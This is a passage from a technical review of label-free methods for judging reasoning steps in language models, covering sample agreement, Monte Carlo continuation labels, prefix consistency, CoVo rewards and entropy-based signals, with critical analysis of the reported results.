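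The extra structure made little difference to accuracy. Over seven benchmarks in law, science, medicine, stories and logic, the method scored 69.4%, while a vote over the same solutions scored 69.0% with about a quarter of the tokens. The method corrected a wrong vote 110 times and overturned a correct one 91 times. It was most useful for ties, where it chose correctly 49.4% of the time, versus 40.9% for a random choice among the tied answers. The 95% interval for that gain is 0.4 to 16.9 points. In one tied tax question, the wrong answer depended on a miscalculation of 28% of $33,217 that appeared in only two solutions, so the right answer had better support.

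Parulekar and colleagues also compared explanations that lead to the same answer, which is more informative about the steps themselves. Claude Opus 5.5 compared the best-supported explanation with another chosen at random from the graph, judging whether the facts came from the problem and the inferences followed. It preferred the best-supported explanation 61% of the time after an adjustment for length. This is some evidence that agreement correlates with sound reasoning, although the margin is modest and the judgments come from a model.

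Agreement can mislead, and Parulekar and colleagues describe support among solutions as "corroboration, not verification". On one medical question, six solutions, half of the total, called the patient's condition an omphalocele, but the conclusion named gastroschisis, a different defect of the abdominal wall. The method chose the right answer, but its explanation still included the wrong diagnosis.

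*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes further with CRAFT, a method that deletes steps that lack support. CRAFT samples five solutions and collects the words that appear in at least 30% of all steps and pass a test of importance. It removes any step whose overlap with this vocabulary is more than one standard deviation below the average. A language model then turns each solution into a graph, and CRAFT combines the five graphs, keeping a link between two steps only if its total weight is high enough. In practice, two or three of the five solutions must contain the link. The model then writes a new solution that follows the combined graph.

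The first filter assumes that the terms in a mistake are "absent from most candidate traces". Ling and colleagues concede that on hard problems many solutions may share the same wrong reasoning, in which case CRAFT can strengthen the error. Their accuracy results don't show how often the assumption holds. CRAFT beat twelve other methods in seven of eight comparisons, but it kept much of its advantage when given only one solution. On OlympiadBench, GPT-5.4-nano scored 44.1% with an ordinary solution, 58.1% with CRAFT and a single sample, and 60.6% with all five. Most of that improvement came from rewriting the solution, which doesn't require agreement between samples.

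The word filter removed 4% to 11% of steps, and the graph filter removed 35% to 70% of what remained. Ling and colleagues conclude that models get most steps right, so a filter this strict must discard many valid ones. Some of this is intentional, because CRAFT is also meant to remove redundant steps. For example, when a solution tries two-digit numbers one by one from 99 downwards, the filter is meant to drop those steps even though every calculation is correct. On a set of logic problems, the graph filter removed 53% of GPT-5.4-nano's steps and 35% of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's. Ling and colleagues attribute the difference to how often each model's solutions divide the same proof in the same way. To that extent, the filter measures how the solutions are organised rather than whether their steps follow logically.

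### Where step matching breaks down

All four methods need some way to decide that two pieces of text correspond, and they do it very differently.

| Method | What it compares | How it finds a match | Use of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSC-GRPO | One step with another whole rollout | Verdict from the model in training | None |
| ConsensusBench | Fixed checkpoints with a solution's text | Rules that standardise formulas and notation | None |
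| Reasoning Consensus | Steps from different graphs | Embeddings, then a check by a larger model | Links from premises to steps |
| CRAFT | Words, then steps and links | Word overlap, then identical graph nodes | Links between steps |

Matching by word overlap misses paraphrases of the same inference, as Ling and colleagues acknowledge, and it can also produce false matches. CRAFT's vocabulary leaves out common logical words, including "not", "some" and "all", so its first filter can't distinguish a claim from its negation. One of the paper's examples of an invalid step depends on such a word, because the solution infers that a particular ship has powerful engines from the premise that some ships do. The later graph stage could separate a claim from its negation, but it relies on a language model producing identical nodes for equivalent steps while working on each solution separately.

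Embeddings recognise paraphrases better but tend to merge steps that differ only in a number. When Parulekar and colleagues removed the check by a larger model, accuracy fell from 69.9% to 67.5%, below the 68.9% from an ordinary vote on the same run. Using Qwen3-8B instead of Qwen3.8-27B for both extraction and checking gave 68.3%, also below the vote. Accurate matching thus depended on a model larger than any that wrote the solutions, so the signal relies on more than agreement between samples.

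For the larger model, human raters judged that 83% of merged pairs made the same claim and that 98% of unmerged pairs made different claims. Missed matches can still change an answer. In one logic question, seven solutions correctly concluded that a statement was uncertain, and five concluded that it was true. The method merged only three of the seven conclusions because their wording varied so much, but it merged four of the five, so it chose "true".

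SSC-GRPO and ConsensusBench accept a match anywhere in a solution, so two solutions that do the same calculations in a different order agree fully. However, a match does not show whether the statement follows from what came before it. SSC-GRPO also gives its judge a step without the preceding lines. If x is the discount in one rollout and the price in another, "x = 20" and "x = 100" look contradictory although both are right. The comparison with GPT-4.1 might not reveal such mistakes, because GPT-4.1 would lack the same context. Graphs keep the links between steps but create more ways to disagree, since two solutions may reach the same statement from different premises, or one may split an inference that the other makes in a single step.

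Steps are hardest to match when solutions use different methods, because a step in one solution may have no counterpart in another. Parulekar and colleagues found that correct solutions from the same model shared 36.9% of their steps, while correct solutions from different models shared 28.5%. If these figures divide the shared steps by all distinct steps in the two solutions, as the paper's other overlap measures do, two solutions of equal length have roughly half of their steps in common. A valid step may still have a match among eleven other solutions, so matching remains possible to a limited extent, but low support is a poor reason to call a step invalid.

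In one physics question, for example, four of the twelve solutions calculated a probability from an inner product, and four others reached the same answer from a ratio of projection lengths. Each method appeared in a third of the solutions, a smaller share than the wrong diagnosis had in the medical question. A 40% cut-off would have rejected both calculations and kept the diagnosis.

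## Agreement among continuations of a partial solution

Steps are hard to match when two solutions take different routes. Another group of methods avoids this problem by comparing only final answers. These methods cut a solution partway through, have a model continue from that prefix several times, and record each continuation's final answer. A program can check that two continuations both end in 100 even if they share no intermediate statement.

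### Monte Carlo step labels

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) used this idea to produce training data for PRMs. For each step, a model writes K continuations from the prefix that ends with that step. In the form given by *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), the step's score is

score = continuations that reach the known answer / K.

A step's score is a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning a probability estimated from random samples. If six of eight continuations reach the known answer, the step scores 0.75. *Math-Shepherd* reports that its automatic labels correlate strongly with human annotations. Xie and colleagues' later comparison with PRM800K was less encouraging.

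The labels also require a lot of sampling, because a solution with 16 steps needs 128 continuations at eight per step. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* reduces the sampling with a binary search for the first error. The search starts by sampling continuations from the middle of the solution. If none reaches the known answer, the error is very likely in the first half. Otherwise the search moves to the second half. A 16-step solution then takes about four rounds of sampling instead of 16.

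Chen, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Learning to Reason via Self-Iterative Process Feedback for Small Language Models*, count a step as correct if more than a set number of its eight continuations reach the known answer. They trained one reward model on these step labels and another on final answers alone, then compared the two on manually annotated GSM8K data. With a 7B DeepSeekMath base model, the reward model trained on step labels was 87.6% accurate and the one trained on final answers was 77.4% accurate, so the continuations did add information. Despite the paper's title, the feedback is not entirely self-generated, because it depends on known answers and a DeepSeekMath model wrote the continuations for solutions by much smaller models such as Gemma-2B.

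*Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards* (2025) still uses this method, labeling each step with 16 continuations. It also collects a second set of labels from GPT-4o.

### Replacing the known answer

Let R(a) be the share of continuations from a partial solution that end in answer a. Monte Carlo labels set a to the known answer, so R(a) estimates how useful a step is to the model that writes the continuations. A label-free version must use a different answer. One option is the most common answer among the continuations. R(a) then measures how concentrated the answers are, much as their entropy does, and can never be zero. Another option is the original solution's answer, so that R(a) measures how reliably the partial solution leads back to the same result.

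The discount problem, where the right answer is 100, shows the difference. The table gives three invented cases with eight continuations each.

| Last step of the prefix | Where continuations end | R, known answer | R, most common answer | R, solution's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid: "so the price was 96"; the model usually checks its work | 100 six times, 96 twice | 6/8 | 6/8 | 6/8 (solution gave 100) |
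| Invalid: "so the price was 96"; the model rarely checks its work | 100 once, 96 seven times | 1/8 | 7/8 | 7/8 (solution gave 96) |
| Valid: "let p be the original price" | 100 three times, 96 five times | 3/8 | 5/8 | 3/8 (solution gave 100) |

When the model usually checks its work, later steps repair the mistake, so the invalid step scores highly on all three measures, including the one that uses the known answer. When the model rarely checks, that measure gives the step a low score, but both label-free scores are at their highest because 96 is the most common answer. In both cases, the valid step has lower label-free scores than the invalid step because it leaves the choice of method open.

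The binary search also has no stopping rule without a known answer. It looks for a prefix from which no continuation succeeds, but at least one continuation always reaches the most common answer. Small samples also add noise. If half of all possible continuations end in a given answer, the standard error with eight samples is about 18 percentage points, so 3/8 and 5/8 could easily come from the same underlying rate.

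### Prefix consistency

Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, use the solution's own answer as the target. They cut each rollout after 75% of its tokens and have the model write one new ending. If the new ending gives the same answer, that answer gets a full vote. Otherwise, the old and new answers each get a reduced vote, which is 1/8 in the version that saves the most tokens. The method can therefore choose an answer that none of the original rollouts gave.

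Suppose five rollouts on the discount problem give 96 and three give 100. All three rollouts with 100 reproduce their answer, but only two of the five with 96 do, and the other three switch to 100. The totals are 3 + 3/8 = 3.375 votes for 100 and 2 + 3/8 = 2.375 votes for 96, so the right answer, 100, wins even though fewer rollouts originally gave it. If all five rollouts with 96 reproduce their answer, 96 wins by 5 votes to 3.

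With only two possible answers, a rollout that switches adds the same amount to both totals, so the result depends on the rollouts that reproduce their answer. Let π be the share of rollouts with the right answer, and let r_C and r_W be the rates at which right and wrong answers reappear. With enough samples, the right answer wins if π × r_C > (1 − π) × r_W, or

π > r_W/(r_C + r_W).

A plain vote needs π above 50%. On FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of hard science questions, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B reproduced 66.0% of its right answers and 22.3% of its wrong ones, which would lower the threshold to about 25%. On AIME 2025, the same model's rates were 95.5% and 61.7%, for a threshold of about 39%. These thresholds are only illustrative because real questions usually have more than two candidate answers.

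The experiments covered five open models with 9 to 120 billion parameters on FrontierScience-Olympiad and three mathematics competitions: HMMT February 2026, AIME 2025 and Brumo 2025. Right answers reappeared more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, by 7.4 to 60.3 percentage points. Prefix consistency was the best predictor of a right answer in 15 of the 20, ahead of measures such as the model's token probabilities and its evaluation of its own answer. Its AUROC in those 15 cases ranged from 0.63 to 0.80, where chance is 0.5.

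Iwase and colleagues found that the weighted vote usually needs fewer tokens than plain voting. It achieved 99% of plain voting's improvement over a single rollout with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens, and at most 21 times fewer, counting the tokens in the new endings. The method did worse than plain voting for Nemotron3-30B on AIME 2025, where a single rollout was right 90.2% of the time and voting could raise accuracy only to 96.7%.

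All of these results concern answers rather than steps. The cut also falls at a fixed share of the tokens, which may be in the middle of a step. If a continuation does not repeat a wrong answer, the model may have repaired an error in the first three quarters, or the original error may have come after the cut. If it does repeat the wrong answer, the prefix probably contains the mistake, but the score does not show which step it is in.

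Wrong answers generally reappeared more often in mathematics than in science. Iwase and colleagues hypothesize that mathematical errors may be internally consistent miscalculations, while errors in science may come from more diffuse gaps in knowledge. They also found that right answers reappear less often on harder problems, while the rate for wrong answers changes little. The signal is therefore weaker on the problems where a plain vote is most likely to fail.

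### Path-consistency

Path-consistency saves computation by reusing prefixes. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2024) divide 20 rollouts into four windows of five. After the first window, they check whether the most common answer has enough support to pass a confidence threshold. If it does, they collect the first step of each rollout that gave this answer, and the rollouts in the next window continue from steps chosen at random from this collection. Later windows can reuse the first two steps and then the first three, so the model has less to write each time.

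With Llama3-8B on GSM8K, the method was up to 28.9% faster than ordinary voting. It reached that speed with no confidence threshold, and accuracy rose from 64.1% to 66.6%. With a threshold of 0.8, accuracy was 67.8%, but the method was only 17.4% faster. It was up to 48.3% faster on the word problems in SVAMP, but on Ruin Names, a commonsense task, accuracy without a threshold fell from 76.0% to 71.2%.

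In a separate comparison on GSM8K, path-consistency used 57.8% fewer tokens than ordinary voting, with accuracy of 67.8% against 68.4%. Much of this saving came from path-consistency using 20 rollouts, while ordinary voting used 40.

Path-consistency compares the rollouts' answers, not their reasoning paths, and then reuses the opening steps of the rollouts that agree. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they extract these prefixes "without knowing if the extracted reasoning paths are 'better'". Later rollouts also share steps with earlier ones, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent samples.

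Zhu and colleagues examine this risk using a simplified model with one right and one wrong answer. They conclude that reusing prefixes does no harm if the first vote is right at least half the time, and that path-consistency amplifies whatever ordinary voting would do. In the discount example, where each rollout is right with probability 3/8, five rollouts have a 72% chance of giving 96 a majority. If 96 wins and there is no threshold, the next window would start from "20% of 80 is 16", and nearly all of its rollouts would probably end in 96.

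### CoVo's consistency and volatility

A method can also estimate where a prefix leads without writing any continuations. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, presented at the NeurIPS conference, do this with CoVo, a label-free reward for reinforcement learning. CoVo samples 16 solutions to a problem and collects their distinct final answers. It then cuts each solution after every step and measures how probable the model finds each candidate answer at that point. The distance from prefix sᵢ to answer y is

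d(sᵢ, y) = −(1/|y|) Σⱼ log P(yⱼ | sᵢ, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁),

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. A smaller distance means a more probable answer. The model only has to read the candidate answers, which is much cheaper than writing continuations. In the team's timings, a 7B model read 3,548 tokens per second and wrote 87.

Suppose a solution τ has T prefixes, numbered from 0 (the question alone) to T − 1. CoVo defines two quantities:

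Con(τ) = (1/T) × number of prefixes at which the solution's own answer is nearest

Vol(τ) = (1/T) × number of the last prefix at which another answer is nearer.

Consistency is high if most of a solution's prefixes are nearer to its own final answer than to another answer, and volatility is high if a prefix close to the end is still nearer to another answer. For example, if a solution ending in 96 has five prefixes, numbered 0 to 4, and only prefixes 0 and 2 are nearer to 100, consistency is 3/5 and volatility is 2/5.

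On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, average consistency was 0.82 for solutions with right answers and 0.24 for those with wrong ones. On MATH-500, average volatility was 0.27 for solutions with right answers and 0.82 for those with wrong ones. Some of these differences may come from how often the model gives each answer. If it tends to answer 100 when given only the question, any solution that ends in 100 has an advantage before its first step.

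The reward combines the two quantities for all G solutions that share a final answer. CoVo treats each solution as an arrow whose length is its consistency and whose angle, in radians, is its volatility. It adds the arrows and divides the length of the result by G:

r = (1/G) √[(Σ Conᵢ cos Volᵢ)² + (Σ Conᵢ sin Volᵢ)²].

Every solution in the group gets this same reward, so CoVo does not distinguish a solution with an invalid step from others that reach the same answer. A separate curiosity bonus favours text to which the model assigns lower probability, with a penalty to limit the effect of extremely improbable tokens. The bonus is meant to keep the solutions varied and does not depend on whether the unusual steps are valid.

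Volatility affects this reward less than the name CoVo suggests. If only one solution reaches an answer, the reward equals that solution's consistency, and volatility has no effect. When several solutions share an answer, volatility affects the reward only through differences between the solutions. For example, two solutions that each have consistency 0.5, with volatilities of 0.4 and 0.9, get a reward of 0.5 × cos(0.25), or about 0.48. If the steadier solution's volatility rose to 0.9, the reward would rise to 0.50.

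Zhang, Yao and colleagues also tested a simpler reward, the average of consistency minus volatility, which would fall from −0.15 to −0.40 in this example. They state that the two rewards respond to volatility in the same direction, but this is not true of the published formula.

The training questions came without answers. The table shows averages over the paper's seven test sets, which cover mathematics, science and commonsense reasoning. REINFORCE++, the reinforcement learning algorithm that CoVo builds on, uses rewards from known answers here. TTRL rewards the majority answer.

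| Model | Before training | REINFORCE++, known answers | TTRL, majority answer | CoVo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 41.8 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 51.8 | 54.4 | 54.4 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.1 | 64.0 | 63.5 | 64.0 |

CoVo matched training on known answers, but majority voting also did so for the two 3B models and came close for the 7B model. CoVo, which also uses the intermediate steps of solutions, beat majority voting by 0.3 to 0.6 points. For both Qwen models, more than half of that gain came from AMC-23, where CoVo solved one more of the 40 problems than majority voting did. Differences this small could be due to chance.

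The ablations show that most of the benefit comes from the reward based on consistency and volatility. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 63.6% on MATH-500 before training, 68.2% after training with the full method, 68.0% without the curiosity bonus and 61.8% with the bonus alone. Replacing the arrow formula with the simple difference gave 67.8% with the bonus and 66.4% without it. None of the ablations removes volatility while keeping consistency, so they do not show whether volatility contributes anything.

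Zhang, Yao and colleagues argue that CoVo avoids rewarding problems where every sample is wrong, because wrong solutions have low consistency. This is plausible if the wrong solutions reach different answers. But if all 16 solutions give the same wrong answer, CoVo has no other answer to compare it with, and each solution has a consistency of 1.

### Self-consistency sampling for images and text

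*Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* adds a reward for agreement among continuations to a main reward based on known answers. The method, self-consistency sampling (SCS), is for multiple-choice questions about images, where a model can guess the right option after faulty reasoning. SCS cuts a solution short, adds random noise to the image and samples several continuations. If N continuations give |A| distinct answers, the extra reward is c(N − |A|)/N, where c sets its strength. With four continuations, it is 0.75c if they all agree and 0.5c if they give two different answers. Continuations can earn this reward by agreeing on a wrong answer, but the main reward still depends on the known answer.

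Adding SCS to RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each rollout with the others in its group, raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 57.8% to 65.5%. The gain with GRPO was much smaller, from 63.6% to 64.5%. With RLOO, changing the image and resampling from a prefix each added about 5 points when used alone, so part of the benefit came from changing the image, which text-only methods don't do.

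Human readers also checked the reasoning behind 100 right answers per benchmark, which is closer to a test of step validity. They found unfaithful reasoning in 150 of 600 answers (25.0%) before training and 127 of 600 (21.2%) after training with SCS. The difference is about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The comparison also has no model trained with RLOO alone, so it doesn't show how much of the change came from the consistency reward.

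### Reproducibility along a solution

These methods all measure how reproducible an outcome is from a given prefix. As a solution nears its end, less remains to be written, so its own answer becomes easier to reproduce, even if an early step was invalid. Raw scores therefore tend to favour late steps.

Measuring how much each step changes the score would reduce this problem, but it would locate the step where the solution settles on an answer, which may not be where it goes wrong. In the discount example, the score for 96 probably rises from 5/8 to nearly 1 at the true statement "20% of 80 is 16", so it can barely rise at the invalid inference "so the price was 96". The valid equation "0.8p = 80" raises the score for 100 even more, from 3/8 to nearly 1.

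## Entropy and confidence measured step by step

Entropy measures how widely the sampled continuations spread over the answers they give. It doesn't require choosing an answer first, as counting how many continuations reach an answer does. A related entropy comes directly from the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word, so it needs no extra samples.

### Semantic entropy

A model can word the same answer in many ways, so entropy over exact texts exaggerates its uncertainty. Kuhn and colleagues in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues in 2024 addressed this by measuring the spread over meanings, with the aim of detecting fabricated answers. The model first writes k samples for a question. Another model then checks which samples entail each other, meaning that each follows from the other. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes the grouping rule: a sample joins an existing group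 if it and a member of that group entail each other, and otherwise starts a new one. If p(c) is the share of samples in group c, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c).

Farquhar and colleagues weight the groups by the model's probabilities for the samples, but many later methods just count the samples in each group. In the discount example, counting gives the 0.95 bits calculated earlier, or 0.66 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

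Semantic entropy can predict wrong answers well. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, used a count-based version to decide when a small model should pass a question to a larger one. On GSM8K, it separated the small model's wrong answers from its right ones with an AUROC of 0.871. But on synthetic arithmetic problems, a rule based only on the number of digits and operations did about as well, so the entropy may have measured only how hard those questions were.

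SEED-GRPO, the alternative to SSC-GRPO described earlier, computes semantic entropy over final answers. This gives one value per question, which can't be used to distinguish valid steps from invalid ones in the same solution.

### Three measures for a step

Papers use the word "entropy" for at least three different measures of uncertainty at a step:

- **Next-step entropy:** the model writes several possible next steps from the same prefix, and the entropy is taken over their meanings.
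- **Answer entropy:** the model finishes the solution several times from the same prefix, and the entropy is taken over the final answers.
- **Token entropy:** the entropy of the model's distribution over the next token (a word or part of a word), averaged over the tokens in a step. Confidence scores use the same probabilities.

The table shows how these can differ in three invented cases from the discount problem.

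| What the samples do next | Is the next step valid? | Next-step entropy | Answer entropy | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half write "the discount is a fifth of the original price" and half write "the original price is 80 plus the discount"; all reach 100 | Yes, both steps | High | Zero | High where the two steps diverge |
| After "20% of 80 is 16", all conclude that the price was 96, in varied wording | No | Zero | Zero | High where the wording varies |
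| After "20% of 80 is 16", all write "so the price was 96" | No | Zero | Zero | Low |

In the first case, the model is uncertain because it has two sound next steps, and neither entails the other. In the last case, the model is wrong even though it is certain by every measure.

Next-step entropy is the closest step-level equivalent of semantic entropy, but there seem to be no published tests of it against step labels. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) defines a similar quantity over the most recent steps of a single solution. For five recent steps, the entropy ranges from zero when they all make the same point to log 5, or about 1.61 nats, when each makes a different point. This measures how repetitive the solution has become, not how much the model's possible next steps disagree. In practice, the paper's method uses a faster detector of repeated steps instead of calculating this entropy,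 because grouping the steps would take too long.

*Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) applies step-level entropy to a judge model. The judge writes several critiques of a step, each ending in a verdict, and the method calculates the entropy of the verdicts. The entropy is zero when all the verdicts agree, even if they all accept an invalid step.

### Token entropy and invalid steps

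Token entropy takes the least compute of the three measures. *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Meta-Cognition, but Need a Good Lens* (2025) describes two ways to turn it into a correctness score. One is the reciprocal of a step's average token entropy, so steps score higher when the model is more certain. The other penalises a step whose entropy is higher than the previous step's.

Both scores also vary with harmless choices of wording. In an example from *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026), a model gives the word "At" a probability of only 0.252, although, according to the paper, the model is unlikely to be uncertain about the reasoning at that point.

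In *InfoDensity*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the change in entropy against the human labels in ProcessBench. Five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters read the solutions, and the team compared correct steps with the first incorrect step in each flawed solution. The change in entropy distinguished the two with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.53, practically chance. The models were mostly reading solutions written by other models, though, and a model's uncertainty about its own steps might be more informative.

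More encouragingly, *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that token entropy was higher on average in invalid segments than in valid ones (p < 0.001). However, a difference in averages does not show how often entropy would classify a single segment correctly. The comparison also includes invalid segments after the first error, whereas Wei and colleagues excluded everything after that point.

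Results for whole solutions are mixed too. According to *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), the token entropy of two Qwen models fell at similar rates in right and wrong solutions to AIME 2024 problems. In *Know What You Know* (2026), entropy over the reasoning predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.745 for a 1.5B model and 0.700 for a 7B model. Entropy over the final answer did slightly better, at 0.778 and 0.738.

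Choosing the most certain solution can lower accuracy. In *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, Gwak, Son and Kim (2025) sampled five solutions per problem and tried several rules for choosing one. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B's solutions averaged 67% accuracy. Choosing the solution with the lowest entropy gave 60%, and choosing the one with the fewest sudden changes in entropy gave 69%. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the average was 40%, and the two rules gave 48% and 53%, respectively. The test set is small, so these differences are imprecise, but they give little support to the idea that lower entropy means better reasoning.

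### Does answer entropy fall steadily?

Answer entropy ignores wording, and a method can track it along a solution. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, had a model write one solution per problem, split it into steps, and sampled five completions from the prefix ending at each step. The entropies of the five answers form a sequence H₀, H₁, …, H_N. Zhao calls a solution monotone if

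Hₖ₊₁ ≤ Hₖ + 0.01 for every k.

The entropy therefore never rises by more than a small tolerance, but it may stay flat, so a solution whose completions all give the same wrong answer from the first step on counts as monotone.

On 300 GSM8K problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced 221 monotone solutions, of which 152 (68.8%) reached the correct answer. Of the other 79 solutions, 37 (46.8%) did, giving an odds ratio of 2.5. The total fall in entropy, H₀ − H_N, did not predict correct answers (correlation −0.06). Zhao concludes that the shape of the sequence matters more than the size of the fall.

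When Zhao repeated the experiment with three other random seeds, the gap was 5 to 14 points instead of 22. It was 11.5 points on the full GSM8K test set and 33.3 points on MATH-500. Zhao also reports that the result stays the same for any tolerance up to 0.10, but this is weak evidence of robustness because five answers can produce only seven different entropy values, no two of them closer than about 0.105 nats. If all five completions give an answer, changing the tolerance within that range can't affect the result.

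Longer solutions have more chances to break the monotone rule, so length could explain part of the effect. Zhao ranked solutions by several signals and measured the errors that remained as the model answered fewer questions. Ranking shorter solutions first did as well as the monotone rule (0.310 versus 0.311, where lower is better). In a separate analysis that controlled for length and other signs of difficulty, monotone solutions still had about 2.4 times the odds of being right as other solutions.

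None of these tests used step labels, as Zhao acknowledges. A rise in entropy might occur at an invalid step, or at a valid step that reveals a difficulty earlier steps had not accounted for.

### The preregistered reproduction

Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, repeated the study on all of GSM8K and MATH-500 with four open models, after publicly registering the hypotheses and analysis plan. The table shows how much more accurate monotone solutions were than the rest, and how strongly the total fall in entropy correlated with correct answers.

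| Model | Benchmark | Monotone solutions | Accuracy gap, points | Correlation for total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | 56.3% | +9.6 | −0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 14.6% | +27.5 | +0.41 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | 69.3% | +20.7 | +0.03 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 30.2% | +7.5 | +0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 51.1% | +21.9 | +0.13 |
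| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 15.7% | +21.9 | +0.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 1.3% | +48.9 | +0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 0.6% | +10.0 | +0.38 |

A steady fall in entropy predicted correct answers for all three standard models on both benchmarks. The DeepSeek model, which was distilled from a larger reasoning model, had only 17 monotone solutions on GSM8K and three on MATH-500, too few for its accuracy gaps to mean much. The number of times entropy rose was a more robust signal and predicted wrong answers in all eight tests. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, accuracy fell from 88.8% with no rises to 84.2% with one, 69.9% with two and 47.1% with three or more.

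Zhao's claim that the total fall does not matter held only for Qwen and Mistral on GSM8K. Zhao had tested it only for Qwen on GSM8K, so the original result replicated but did not generalise.

In an exploratory analysis, the entropy at the last step alone separated right from wrong answers better than the monotone rule in all eight tests, and better than the number of rises in seven. Cochran concludes that the final entropy mattered in these runs, not whether the entropy fell steadily. Part of this advantage came from the scoring, because the same five completions supplied both the last entropy and the answer that Cochran graded. When Cochran graded the original solution's answer instead, in a smaller run on MATH-500, the AUROC of the last entropy fell from 0.772 to 0.698, while that of the number of rises stayed at 0.660.

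The way the method divides a solution into steps also matters. Cochran's prompt asked for each step on its own line, but the program split solutions at blank lines. Mistral often followed the instruction literally, so the program treated many of its solutions as a single step and excluded 14.0% of its GSM8K problems. Splitting at every new line would have raised the median number of steps from 2 to 8 for Mistral and from 7 to 25 for Qwen. A solution with two or three measured points can easily be monotone, which probably helps explain why Mistral has the highest share of monotone solutions in the table. Cochran did not rerun the full analysis with the finer division, so its effect on the accuracy gaps is unknown.

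The 600-token limit on solution length was another possible source of error because it cut off 36.0% of Qwen's MATH-500 solutions. Unfinished solutions tend to have high final entropy and to be wrong, which could have created a false link between the total fall in entropy and correct answers. Raising the limit to 1,280 tokens reduced the unfinished share to 3.2%, but the correlation did not shrink. Its 95% interval moved from 0.34–0.49 to 0.42–0.57, and the accuracy gap changed only from 27.5 to 25.4 points.

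Length limits may still have distorted the DeepSeek results. The model scored only 34.0% on GSM8K, which Cochran attributes to the 600-token limit. But in a preliminary sample of 50 problems, about 87% of its solutions finished within that limit. The separate 150-token limit on each completion might be a better explanation, since a wordy model may not reach an answer before the cutoff.

### The stepwise informativeness assumption

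A fall in answer entropy means that the model is settling on an answer, which may be the wrong one. Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, state the condition under which falling entropy should track correctness. Let δₖ be the fall in answer entropy at step k, and let P be the probability that the model will reach a right answer. The gain from the step is

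Δₖ = log(P after the step / P before the step).

The assumption is that Δₖ is positive on average over all steps with δₖ > 0. Individual steps can still reduce entropy while making the right answer less likely.

The discount problem violates this condition. Suppose the model starts with a 3/8 chance of reaching 100 and then writes "20% of 80 is 16", which reduces the chance to 2%. Entropy falls from 0.66 to about 0.10 nats, but the gain is log(0.02/0.375), or −2.93. If the model instead writes "0.8p = 80" and the chance rises to 98%, entropy falls by the same amount and the gain is +0.96. Since the model takes the first route in five of eight samples, the average gain is about −1.47.

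The condition is demanding for a general reason. Before a step, a model's chance of reaching the right answer equals its average chance over all the steps it might write next, so if some steps raise that chance, others must lower it. The condition can hold only if the drops occur mainly at steps that leave the model no more certain than before, which is more plausible when the model is usually right.

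Some work, such as *Rethinking Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Training* (2024), assumes that a right answer becomes more likely as semantic entropy falls. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues tested this indirectly by correlating answer entropy with the negative log probability of the known answer along each solution. A positive correlation means that the right answer tends to become more likely as entropy falls. The table shows results for seven of their sixteen models.

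| Model | Training | GSM8K | MATH (algebra) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | −0.32 | −0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Base | −0.30 | −0.62 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Instruction-tuned | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Base | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled | Fine-tuned and trained with rewards | 0.80 | −0.77 |

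Training on correct solutions generally strengthened the link. Base models, trained only to predict text, often had negative correlations, although the Qwen models were an exception on GSM8K. The team also expects the link to fail when problems are too hard for the model or differ greatly from its training data, and attributes the weaker results on MATH to difficulty. That explanation seems incomplete for the DeepSeek model, which specialises in reasoning but has the lowest correlation in the table. Its solutions may have hit a length limit, as many did in Cochran's experiments.

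Checking the assumption requires known answers, so a label-free method's scores don't show whether the assumption holds on new problems. It is also about final answers, not whether the steps are valid.

### Agreement before the reasoning is finished

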